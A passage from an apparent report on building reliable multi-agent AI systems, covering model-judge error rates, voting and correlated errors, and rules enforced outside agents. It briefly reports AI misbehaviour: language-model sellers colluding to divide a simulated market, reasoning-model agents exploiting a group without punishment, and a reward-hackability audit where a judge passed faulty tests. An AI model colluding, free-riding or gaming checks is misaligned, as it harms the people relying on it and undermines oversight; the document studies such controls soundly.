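Part of the improvement may come from the newer model the judge runs on, GPT-5.2. But the judge's design clearly mattered too, since its first version agreed with people hardly more often than chance. After 32 rounds of changes over three weeks, it agreed with people as often as they agreed with each other. Better criteria alone accounted for about half of the gain. Rajasekaran's evaluator also needed several rounds of changes.

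Evaluators can be too strict as well as too lenient. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models judging short programs without running them rejected many correct ones, and that more elaborate instructions made this worse. On phone tasks, *iOSWorld* (2026) found that a model judge and people disagreed over individual criteria 148 times. The judge was too lenient in 79 of these cases and too strict in 69.

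Because these rates vary so much, the clinic can't take d and f from a published study. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not apply even to another agent. The clinic should have people check a random sample of both accepted and rejected work. It could also remove notes from some correct records and count how many of the gaps the evaluator finds.

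Once the clinic knows both rates, it can correct the evaluator's figures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends an old statistical method for this. If the evaluator accepts a share a of first attempts, the share that is actually correct is

(a − (1 − d)) / (d − f)

In the opening example, the evaluator accepts 76%, so the formula gives (0.76 − 0.20)/0.70, or 80%. When d and f are close together, the divisor is nearly zero and small errors in the estimates make the answer meaningless.

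### Judging work by the same or a related model

Running the worker and the evaluator on the same model is convenient but can raise the false-acceptance rate. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Gains were largest when a model from another family checked the answers and smallest when a model checked its own. The more two models' answers resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

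Stronger models were better at checking the work of other model families but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. They gain little from checking themselves, perhaps partly because they already do so while working. Qwen3 models showed signs of such checking in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. All the models were open-weight with at most 72 billion parameters, and the questions were much simpler than most agent work.

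A model may score its own answers highly because they are better, not because it is biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the model's scores with independent reference judgments of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also estimates the bias statistically, found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own work, while two older Claude models barely did and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every model that judged image descriptions and similar output favoured its own output.

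Evidence from agent work is less clear. In *iOSWorld*, a Gemini judge passed GPT agents' runs about 3 points more often than a judge from GPT's own family did, the opposite of what family bias would produce. Using an evaluator from a different family is a sensible default, but it can still judge badly, and different models can make the same mistakes.

### Running the work instead of reading it

An evaluator that only reads has to rely on what the worker wrote. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that such evaluators judged software repairs largely by the worker's stated reasoning and gave too little weight to the repair itself. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model judge marked 7 of 8 faulty test suites as repaired, but running the suites confirmed only one repair.

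*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of organizing checks with seven coding models. In four of these designs, a separate evaluator started with a fresh context, ran its own checks on the work and sent its findings back to the worker. These four designs solved 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points more command-line tasks than the worker alone, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the cost. On software repairs, they solved 3.9 to 6.6 points more, at almost no extra cost.

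Telling the worker to check itself before finishing usually helped less. On command-line tasks, asking it to inspect its changes added 0.7 points, and asking it to run checks added 2.6. On software repairs, asking it to inspect its changes added 0.5 points, but asking it to run checks lowered the score by 0.5. Rejecting the worker's first claim to be finished added more points but often raised costs by 50% or more.

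These results favour a separate evaluator that can run the work. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test a separate evaluator that could only read the work, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from running it and how much from a fresh view. They also didn't give the lone worker extra attempts to match the cost of using an evaluator.

An evaluator that runs the work needs a safe copy of the system with all its tools and data, which can take a lot of effort to set up for each task. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that reading the work takes less effort but can be less reliable, and that style can sway a judge that only reads. The clinic already has a test installation, so its evaluator can make a booking and open the patient screen with little extra setup.

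### Tests, proofs and other programs

Unlike a model judge, a well-built program gives the same verdict each time, however confident the report sounds. The strictest such program is a proof checker, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Stroebl and colleagues treat it as having no false acceptances, so retrying is safe however many attempts it takes. But the guarantee covers only the statement proved, and a claim like "the clinic can safely use these records" can't be written as a theorem.

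Tests cover only the cases their writers included. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), the tests used to decide when to stop accepted 69 answers from one model and 62 from another. Stricter tests later failed 25 of the 69 and 11 of the 62. No answer rejected by the first tests passed the stricter ones, so all the observed mistakes were false acceptances.

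Even official graders can accept wrong work or reject correct work. *Veritas* examined the grading programs for 82 tasks in a difficult test of AI agents and confirmed such errors in 27. One program compares five totals after a transfer of sales data but doesn't check which customer each sale belongs to, so it gives full marks even if every sale is assigned to "unknown customer". A clinic that only counted its notes could similarly fail to notice that they were all attached to the wrong patients.

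Checks written by models can also introduce errors by rejecting everything, including correct work. Such checks caused 88–96% of the false rejections in the main records of *VerifierBench* (2026). An organization can prevent most of these false rejections by first trying each new check on a known correct example. It should also try each check on a known wrong example, to catch checks that accept everything.

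Tests and model judges can find different faults. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes 504 software repairs that passed tests for the original bug. A model judge rejected 219 of them, for reasons such as hiding the problem or fixing only part of it. Some rejections were wrong, including five that cited compilation errors in code that had compiled. It therefore makes sense to use programs for whatever they can settle, a model for the rest, and a person to review disagreements.

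### When checking is easier than doing

Lu and colleagues found that evaluators brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on factual questions. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid takes a few moments. For a model, checking a fact generally requires the same knowledge as answering the question.

A separate evaluator is useful for checking the conversion of the clinic's 10,000 records, because comparing the results with the originals is easier than writing the conversion program. Deciding whether "do not phone at home" should also stop automatic reminders requires knowing how the clinic works. An evaluator without that knowledge is no better placed to decide than the worker, and asking a receptionist would help more.

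### When an evaluator repays its cost

Let V be the value of a correct result, L the harm done by a wrong one, w the cost of an attempt and c the cost of a check. Let q be the error rate among accepted work. If the organization retries until the evaluator accepts, and attempts are independent, the evaluator repays its cost when

(e − q)(V + L) > (w + c)/s − w

The left side is the value of the errors avoided, and the right side is the extra cost of checks and retries. Suppose a safe migration is worth $1,000 to the clinic, an unsafe one is worth nothing but does no harm, an attempt costs $120 and a check costs $30. With the 80% detection rate from the opening example, the evaluator saves $147 per migration and adds $77 in costs. With 30% detection, it saves $37 and adds $54, so the clinic is better off without it. If an unsafe migration also did $1,000 of harm, the savings would double, and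 even an evaluator with 30% detection would be worth having.

An evaluator can save little when the worker is already very good. If the worker made mistakes in only 2% of migrations, and those mistakes did no further harm, a perfect evaluator could save at most $20, which is less than the cost of one check.

The clinic should also consider spending the evaluator money on a better worker. With the stronger evaluator, it pays about $197 per migration in total, and 5.3% of the results are wrong. If a worker that costs $197 per migration has a lower error rate without an evaluator, the clinic should hire that worker instead.

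## Voting, redundancy and shared errors

The clinic could also spend the money it would spend on an evaluator on more workers, giving three of them the same subtask and keeping whatever answer at least two return. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the workers make the same mistakes.

### The classical case for a majority vote

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result on majority voting in 1785. Suppose several voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and with enough voters it is almost certainly right. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

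Voting can also make a machine more reliable than its parts, as von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed in lectures that he published in 1956. His method feeds the same input to three identical machines and keeps the output that most of them give. If each machine errs with probability η, independently, the chance that at least two err is

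3η² − 2η³

If three voters are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. With five such voters, it is right 99.1% of the time.

Without independence, von Neumann could guarantee only that the majority errs at most 3η of the time, or 30% when each voter's error rate η is 10%. Three voters can then do worse than one. If exactly two voters err whenever there is a mistake, and each of the three possible pairs errs 5% of the time, each voter is wrong 10% of the time but the majority is wrong 15% of the time.

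The count itself can also go wrong. If it gives the opposite result with probability ε, the error rate becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If three voters each err independently with probability η = 10%, their majority vote is worse than a single voter once the chance ε that the counting step reverses the result exceeds about 7.6%. ε is practically zero when a program counts identical answers, but it may be much higher when another language model has to decide which of three free-text answers agree.

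Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability supports both assumptions. The two can conflict when agents read the clinic's notes. Suppose they have to mark which of 200 notes restrict phone calls. Each agent is right on 98% of the 180 ordinary notes, but on only 18% of the other 20, which use the receptionists' own shorthand. Across all 200 notes, each agent is right 90% of the time.

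The agents' mistakes on any given note may well be independent, but most agents get the 20 shorthand notes wrong. Across all 200 notes, the agents are competent, but their mistakes are concentrated on those 20. A majority vote of three agents gets 99.9% of the ordinary notes right and 8.6% of the shorthand ones. Its overall accuracy is 90.7%, compared with the 97.2% that the classical formula predicts.

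Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups can be wrong but still do better than small ones. Accuracy on the clinic's notes falls from 90.7% with three votes to 90.4% with five, so even that theorem's premises don't hold there.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked extremely well on one very long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models working alone managed five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, before their success rate collapsed.

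The researchers' system, MAKER, uses a new agent for every move:

1. The agent receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns one move and the position that results.
2. The system throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It collects answers until one of them has k more votes than any other.
4. The winning position goes to the agent that makes the next move.

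If an agent is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle for an agent that gets 99.9% of moves right, with independent errors:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a flawless solution | Answers needed per move |
|---|---|---|---|
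| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 3.0 |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 1,000 times less likely, so the lead only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that a lead of three would be enough for GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and the model solved the whole puzzle without a mistake. The system settled most moves as soon as it had three answers, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

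The method depends on small steps because answers count as votes for the same result only if they match, and long answers rarely match in every detail. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, giving each agent m moves instead of one multiplies the cost by about 1/p^(m − 1), where p is the chance of getting a single move right. If p is 99.9%, the cost rises about 2.7-fold with 1,000 moves per agent and about 22,000-fold with 10,000.

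Discarding long or badly formatted answers helped by removing some, though not all, of the errors that votes shared. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but they tended to occur on the same moves. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. The number was much higher when the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

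### Why the puzzle suits the method

Towers of Hanoi has nearly every property that makes voting work. The position fits in a few lines, and an agent doesn't need to know how the game reached it. Each position has one correct next move under the strategy, so a program can compare answers exactly. The moves are similar enough that one error rate describes nearly all of them. Because the correct moves are known in advance, Meyerson and colleagues could measure that rate on a sample and choose k before paying for the full run.

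They also gave every agent the strategy, because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and that it's unclear which important problems can be broken into such small steps.

Meyerson and colleagues call the result an example of "multi-agent advantage", but all the agents ran on the same model with the same strategy and differed only in the position they received. The gain therefore came from small steps and repeated sampling, not from combining agents with different roles or abilities. The agents also had no tools, so the result doesn't show that this organization would beat a single agent that could write and run code.

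The evidence for independent errors comes from the same favourable setting. In two runs on 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong both times. This rules out that it makes nearly all its mistakes on the same moves, but its error rate was around one in 1,000, so each run contained only about ten mistakes.

Part of the clinic's migration resembles the puzzle, because converting 10,000 dates is a series of small, similar steps with exact answers. But suppose the old software puts the day first, writing 3 April as 03/04, and nobody has told the agents, so nine out of ten of their answers are 4 March. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right date wins only once in 730 rounds of voting. With a larger required lead, it would win even less often. MAKER's designers state the condition that no wrong answer may be more likely than the right one. The clinic can't check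 whether this condition holds by looking at how decisively the agents vote.

### How often two agents fail together

In the August 2026 preprint *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how much sharing a model makes agents fail together. The lead author also created the contract framework the paper uses. The main experiment had 18,000 missions, which were small retail and financial tasks such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a customer against a watchlist. One agent handed its work to another, and fixed programs, not a model, checked whether each agent had kept the hard constraints in its contract.

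The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model, on Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pairing ran 6,000 missions. The researchers recorded their hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the results.

| Second agent's model | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Overlap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
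| Mistral Small 24B | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

The overlap is the number of missions on which both agents failed, divided by the number on which at least one failed. For two copies of Mistral Small, at least one copy failed on 2,418 missions and both failed on 2,177 of them, an overlap of about 90%. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if their failures were independent.

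Using a different model weakened the link between failures, but the link remained very strong. Once the models differed, using a different vendor made no reliable difference. The odds ratios for Ministral and Gemma were too close to tell apart. Gemma's failures overlapped more, but that comparison is misleading because Ministral is a weaker model, and the 757 missions that it alone failed lower its overlap.

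Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that failures would become less correlated at each step, from the same model to a different model from the same vendor to a model from a different vendor, but they report that this didn't happen at the last step. Because they tested only one substitute from each vendor, the experiment can't show whether mixing vendors helps in general. It also can't fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a weaker or stronger one. They chose to emphasize the odds ratio only after seeing the results, but their original measure was also clearly lower for the pairing with Gemma than for two copies of Mistral Small.

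Some of the shared failures may have passed from one agent to the next, since the second agent received the first one's work. But this can't explain all of them, because in a smaller experiment with three workers that never saw each other's output, the failures of two workers that always ran on Mistral Small overlapped by 83–85%.

These models are small and failed on more than a third of the missions, so the figures may not hold for stronger ones. In a further 1,901 missions, the first agent ran on Grok 4.5, which failed 33 times, and the second on Mistral Small, which failed 113 times. The overlap fell to 29%, partly because the agents' failure rates differed so much. Yet Mistral failed on all 33 missions that Grok failed. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on about two missions. Here too, bad work from Grok may have caused some of Mistral's failures.

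### Shared mistakes in larger groups of models

Two agents can both get a question wrong and still give different answers. A wrong answer is less likely to win a vote when the errors are split this way. If six of 15 agents give the right answer and the other nine each give a different wrong one, the right answer gets the most votes, but it loses if all nine give the same wrong answer.

Models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, when models failed a multiple-choice question, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Equal votes also let the weaker models outvote the best one, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

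At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a better way of combining their answers wouldn't necessarily reach that score. With 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question, some model will sometimes pick the right option by luck, and nothing in the answers shows which model to trust.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds the same pattern on a much larger scale. Pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. Some of these pairs were closely related, such as two Llama models. But one model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

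More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. This reduces what each extra vote adds, but it doesn't make them worse voters overall, because they make fewer mistakes. An older paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), also reports shared errors, among 37 models that took a test of more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On one question they all chose the same wrong option, and on six more 36 of them did. A few of these cases could be errors in the answer key, which would also make good models agree on an answer marked wrong.

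Statistical programs simpler than language models can also share errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which the three agents were such programs, of different types. Joint errors were 3.5 times as common as they would have been if the agents had erred independently, and 57% of errors occurred when the agents agreed.

Voting is still useful. In the debate experiments by Choi and colleagues, a plain vote beat both a single run and the debate. Voting helps most when mistakes are accidental and least when a question misleads every agent. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the instructions between attempts so that an unlucky phrase doesn't affect every vote. This could help with a confusing instruction, but the clinic's agents still wouldn't know how the old software writes dates.

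To settle whether the day or the month comes first in a date, a voter needs different information from the other voters. One agent could infer the order from other dates, such as 25/04, which make sense only with the day first. Another could check the converted appointments against the days the clinic was open. A receptionist could answer the question in a few seconds. Each of these would help more than a tenth copy of the same agent reading the same ten-character date.

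### Backups and chains

Shared failures are harmful when one agent is supposed to back up another. Suppose two agents each fail on 10% of tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1%. With an overlap of 90%, as Bhardwaj and colleagues measured for two copies of Mistral Small, the share on which both fail is

2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / (1 + 0.90)

or about 9.5%. The backup rescues only one failed task in 19.

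This is an illustration, because the measured overlap comes from agents that failed nearly 40% of the time, and overlap changes with the failure rate. The odds ratio changes less. If it stays at 784, both agents fail on 9.0% of tasks. With the ratio of 107 measured for Gemma, both fail on 7.5%. A different model is therefore a better backup than a second copy, but still much worse than one that fails independently.

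Shared failures have the opposite effect on a chain, in which every stage must succeed, because overlapping failures spoil fewer tasks in total. Suppose 100 clinics each migrate their records, with one agent reading the old records and another writing the new ones, and each agent fails at ten clinics. If both fail at the same ten, 90 migrations succeed, but if they fail at ten different clinics each, only 80 do.

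| Two agents that each fail 10% of the time | Independent failures | 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds (backup) | 99% | 90.5% |
| Both succeed (chain) | 81% | 89.5% |

When the two agents tend to fail together, the chance that both fail and the chance that both succeed are higher than under independence by the same amount. That amount is the covariance of their failures, which is about 8.5 percentage points here.

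In the experiment with two copies of Mistral Small, both agents succeeded on 59.7% of missions, and at least one succeeded on 63.7%. If their failures had been independent, these figures would have been 38.1% and 85.4%. Assuming independence therefore underestimated the reliability of a chain, in which both agents must succeed, and greatly overestimated that of a backup, in which one success is enough.

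A majority vote among three agents also provides redundancy, since the group can succeed even if one agent fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which each of three workers succeeds 61% of the time and two successes are enough. If the workers are independent, the group fails 33.8% of the time. If their outcomes are about as correlated as those measured between copies of one model, the group fails roughly 37% of the time. A single worker fails 39% of the time, so tripling the computing lowers the failure rate by only about two percentage points.

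An evaluator is also meant to catch the worker's errors. The clinic shouldn't estimate its benefit by multiplying the two agents' error rates, because that assumes their errors are independent. If both agents read "do not phone at home" as a remark about home visits, the evaluator will approve the worker's error, however accurate it is on other records.

### Guarantees without independence

An operator can calculate a minimum reliability for a chain without knowing how its failures are related. The worst case is that no two stages ever fail on the same task, so that each failure spoils a different one. If stage i succeeds with probability p_i and there are m stages, the chance R that all of them succeed satisfies

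max(0, Σp_i − (m − 1)) ≤ R ≤ the smallest p_i

For three stages that each succeed 95% of the time, R, the probability that all of them succeed, is between 85% and 95%. Assuming independence gives 85.7%, which is only slightly above the lower limit that holds without that assumption. But for four stages that each succeed 75% of the time, R could be anywhere from 0% to 75%. The lower limit is useful only when the stages are very reliable.

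Measuring how often stages succeed together can raise the guaranteed rate at which they all succeed. Suppose three stages, A, B and C, each succeed on 90% of tasks. Those rates alone guarantee only that all three succeed on at least 70% of tasks. Now suppose tests show that every pair succeeds together on 89.5% of tasks. Then A succeeds while C fails on only 0.5% of tasks. Even if B also succeeds on all of those tasks, all three stages succeed on at least 89% (89.5% minus 0.5%).

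Bhardwaj and colleagues extend this reasoning to larger groups and allow for sampling error. A group of four workers has 16 possible patterns of success and failure. A program searches all the probability distributions over these patterns that fit the measurements. The certified reliability is the lowest chance, under any of these distributions, that all four workers succeed.

This method was tested on four workers running on the same model, using 717 missions. The success rates of single workers and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.55%, at 95% confidence, on the share of missions where all four succeed. Adding the success rates of groups of three raised the bound to 41.16%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3%. Most of the remaining gap is an allowance for sampling error. If the measured rates had been exact, the two bounds would have been 50.8% and 52.7%.

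This method is most useful when an operator has tested parts of an organization together but hasn't run the whole. An operator that can run the whole should count the successes instead. In this case, counting them over the same 717 missions would have supported a minimum success rate of about 50%.

The alternative of fitting a standard statistical model of correlated failures gives a higher figure, but that figure can be badly wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed three components for which the usual model fits every single and pairwise success rate perfectly but puts the chance that all three succeed at 39.2% instead of 33.0%. A minimum for this chance, calculated from the model, should have been correct in about 95% of trials. It was correct in 36% with 250 observations and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data made the estimate more precise without moving it closer to the truth.

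Operators also tend to watch results as they arrive and stop testing when the numbers look good, which makes ordinary confidence limits invalid. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore adapt a method that works like a series of bets. Suppose a company that migrates records for many clinics wants to show that its organization of agents is more than 80% reliable. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. It can make that claim if the score ever reaches 20, which takes 26 successes in a row or a longer run with some failures.

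If the organization's chance of success on each task is at most 80%, whatever happened on earlier tasks, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the company checks it. In simulations of 8,000 organizations that were exactly 80% reliable, 4.7% reached 20 within 500 tasks. The method doesn't require the agents' failures to be independent, because it uses only whether the whole organization succeeded. But the claim covers only the models, tasks and arrangement that the company tested, so the company has to restart the score at 1 after a model update.

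## Rules enforced outside the agents, and who may change them

Test results no longer apply once an operator changes the model. A rule that software enforces outside the agents can stay in force after the change. One example is the clinic's rule that no worker may delete patient data without a person's approval.

The clinic can enforce this rule in two ways. It can give workers a database account without permission to delete, which makes deletion impossible. Or it can leave deletion possible, check the logs for it, and penalize whoever was responsible. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) calls the first method regimentation and the second enforcement. Since people commonly use "enforcement" for both, "sanctioning" is a clearer name for the second.

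### Preventing an act or punishing it

Regimentation stops both careless and hostile agents, as long as every route to the act passes through the control. Like any monitor, though, it works only on acts that software can recognize beforehand. A strict block also stops acts the clinic would want. For example, a worker that creates 40 duplicate appointments by mistake can't remove them until somebody with permission steps in.

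An enforcer can establish the facts before imposing a sanction, so sanctions suit rules that take judgement to apply. However, the harm has already happened by then, and a penalty deters only an agent or company with something to lose.

*Institutional AI* (2026) tests sanctions on language models that act as sellers in a simulated market, where they could gain by colluding to divide the market. In one version, their instructions forbid this, but sellers that collude anyway face no penalty. In another, software fines offenders and sends every seller a notice each round with its status, such as "under review", and advice on how to recover from a penalty. The software never rewrites a seller's decisions, so the sanctions can work only if the sellers respond to them.

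That response seems to vary between models. *PAVE* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free riders, who benefit from other members' contributions without making their own, and one that punished nobody. Agents running on GPT-4o joined the group with punishments and cooperated, while agents running on reasoning models joined the other group and exploited it. An operator that relies on sanctions therefore needs regimentation to prevent agents from opting out of them.

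### Electronic institutions

An electronic institution is a machine-readable specification of roles, permitted messages and duties, together with software that applies it to whichever agents take part. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes such software for systems open to agents from many developers, where some agents may be selfish or fraudulent. A designer draws the institution in an editor called ISLANDER, and the AMELI software loads and runs the resulting file.

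The specification divides activity into scenes. Each scene is a graph whose nodes are the possible states of a conversation and whose arrows are permitted messages or time limits. The scene also sets how many agents may play each role and when they may enter or leave.

Every outside agent can communicate with the institution only through its governor, a program that passes on its messages. A scene manager checks each message against the graph and the conversation so far. Other programs admit agents to the institution and control their movement between scenes.

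Esteva and colleagues illustrate this with a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Traders first gather in a meeting room. When enough of them are interested in the same goods, a trade manager opens a trading room, and each trader enters it as a buyer or a seller. In one session, a buyer named BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at €18. The table extends this case with invented figures:

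| Step | Attempted action | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BIGWire enters as a buyer | Buyers may enter now, and there is room for one more | Admitted |
| 2 | BIGWire bids for 0 units at €18 | The bid breaks a constraint in the specification | Rejected, and the governor tells BIGWire |
| 3 | BIGWire bids for 10 units at €18 | The bid is valid | Passed on |
| 4 | Two sellers offer 10 units at €16 and €17 each | Sellers may make offers now | Passed on |
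| 5 | BIGWire accepts the €17 offer | Buyers may accept only the lowest offer | Rejected |
| 6 | BIGWire accepts the €16 offer | This is the lowest offer | Accepted, and BIGWire now owes €160 |
| 7 | BIGWire pays €160 | The payment matches the debt | The duty ends |

BIGWire's governor keeps track of the debt with a rule that, in simplified form, is

done(accept offer) and not done(pay) → obliged(pay)

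AMELI can regiment prohibitions by discarding invalid messages, as in steps 2 and 5. It can't regiment the duty to pay this way, because discarding messages doesn't make a buyer send one. The market would have to penalize buyers that don't pay, or take a deposit before they bid. The clinic can handle some duties by attaching them to something it controls. For example, it can refuse to accept a migration until the worker submits its list of skipped records.

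Esteva and colleagues demonstrate the software but don't measure how well it protects a market. Its guarantees cover only what passes through the governors, so two buyers that can also email each other could still fix their bids. An operator can replace all the rules by loading a new file, without modifying the agents. Anyone else who gains access to that file can also change the rules.

### A simulated mining settlement

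Designers of electronic institutions built them so that the rules would hold whatever happened inside the agents. In *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden of the company Taniwha AI set out to test this by changing the agents and the rules separately in a simulated mining settlement called Copperhollow.

The settlement's physical events, such as wear on the mine and collapses, follow from its current state without any random element. Its software keeps a ledger, a record to which entries can be added but never changed. When an inhabitant attempts an act, the software compares the act with the actual state of the settlement. It then either enters the act in the ledger or refuses it and gives a reason that other programs can read. The inhabitant's identity and beliefs make no difference. (A belief here is just a stored statement that an inhabitant can act on.)

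In the first set of experiments, the inhabitants were fixed programs without a language model, and only the rules of evidence varied. Saboteurs cut the mine's supports at night, and the rock faces collapsed days later. A tribunal then either identified the sabotage, blamed an innocent inhabitant, or left the collapse unexplained. Tool marks could reveal sabotage, but the tribunal didn't look closely at a rock face that someone already believed to be failing.

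This rule had a flaw. A warning about a face recorded its present condition but not its previous one, so a face that had been sound the day before looked the same as one that had been failing for weeks. The repair was to store the previous reading with each warning, so that a sudden change led the tribunal to look closely. The researchers compared both versions on 107 verdicts about sabotaged faces:

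| Verdict | Without the previous reading | With the previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage identified | 35 | 75 |
| Unexplained | 28 | 28 |
| Innocent inhabitant blamed | 44 | 4 |

The tribunal left just as many collapses unexplained, so it didn't avoid false accusations by becoming more cautious. The researchers knew the repair had worked once, so they repeated the comparison on ten new simulated histories. Accusations of innocent inhabitants fell in five of these and rose in none.

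The flaw was also hard to notice. When the researchers removed the previous reading from half of the warnings, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 out of 102 verdicts. The tribunal still reached as many verdicts as before, and one routine health indicator improved. The problem was visible only in the number of warnings the tribunal had classed as sudden. The clinic's evaluator could fail in a similar way if the migration stopped recording which old field each value came from.

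More evidence didn't always help the tribunal. When the tool marks were unreadable, a tribunal that could consult the inhabitants' beliefs blamed an innocent person in 60 of 102 cases and got none right. A tribunal without access to those beliefs left all 102 unexplained. The beliefs became useful once the experiment included an inhabitant who had seen the saboteur. Correct identifications then rose in nine of 11 histories, and none of the 32 verdicts that relied on such a witness named the wrong person.

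### Changing the agents under fixed rules

In the second set of experiments, Marsden and colleagues kept the rules fixed and changed the inhabitants' minds, as they call the programs that make the decisions. They chose five properties in advance and checked whether each one held:

1. There is a single accepted history.
2. The software refuses every invalid act and states a reason.
3. A new mind can recover its duties from the institution's records.
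4. The software never accepts the same work twice.
5. The software never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

All five properties held in every run, although the inhabitants' behaviour changed a great deal:

| Change to the minds | Effect on behaviour | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the filter on which observations to store | Beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021 on average, and accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per run | No inhabitant attempted an invalid act |
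| Stopping minds in the middle of a task and starting new ones | The first accepted act came 20 simulated minutes after the stop | The new minds recovered their duties and repeated no work |
| Replacing every mind with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Many more accepted acts per run | None of the model's 2,581 claims of a completed duty was false |
| Telling every mind the same falsehood | Minds that accepted it made 837 to 992 futile attempts per run | The software refused all 5,455 invalid attempts |

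The restarts are the most useful result for an organization that replaces its workers. The language model kept no memory between sessions, so after a restart it had only the information the institution supplied. It still repeated no completed work in any of three runs. If the clinic records every finished batch outside the worker, the clinic can also replace the worker halfway through the migration.

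The last row of the table shows the limits of such protection. The rules kept a false claim about a batch of goods that had never existed out of the accepted history, but the minds that believed it still wasted about a week of simulated time on it, while those told to distrust the source wasted none.

The minds the researchers built also handled refusals badly. A clear reason for a refusal helps only if the agent uses that reason. These minds tried 39 to 42 times per run to use a resource that someone else had reserved, while the language model stopped after one to three attempts.

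### Whether the rules hold by construction

Marsden and colleagues argue that these properties needed testing even though the software was written to guarantee them. Engineers also design databases to stay consistent, they point out, and still have to test whether a database does so under load. They report that invalid attempts tested the first four properties in the experiments, but that the fifth held without being tested, because the language model never made a false claim of completion for the software to reject.

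This answers part of the objection, but the large totals make the test look broader than it was. The researchers traced 5,448 of the 5,455 refused attempts to the one planted falsehood, so nearly all the refusals were of the same kind of act. The 2,581 true claims are no evidence of how the software would treat a false one. The second set of experiments is best read as a check for bugs and gaps in the enforcement, and it found none.

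The objection is weaker against the first set, whose results didn't follow from the design. The researchers had predicted that as the evidence got worse, the tribunal would first reach fewer verdicts and only later reach wrong ones. Two results contradicted this. Removing the previous readings led the tribunal to make more errors without becoming less decisive, and hiding the beliefs improved its performance.

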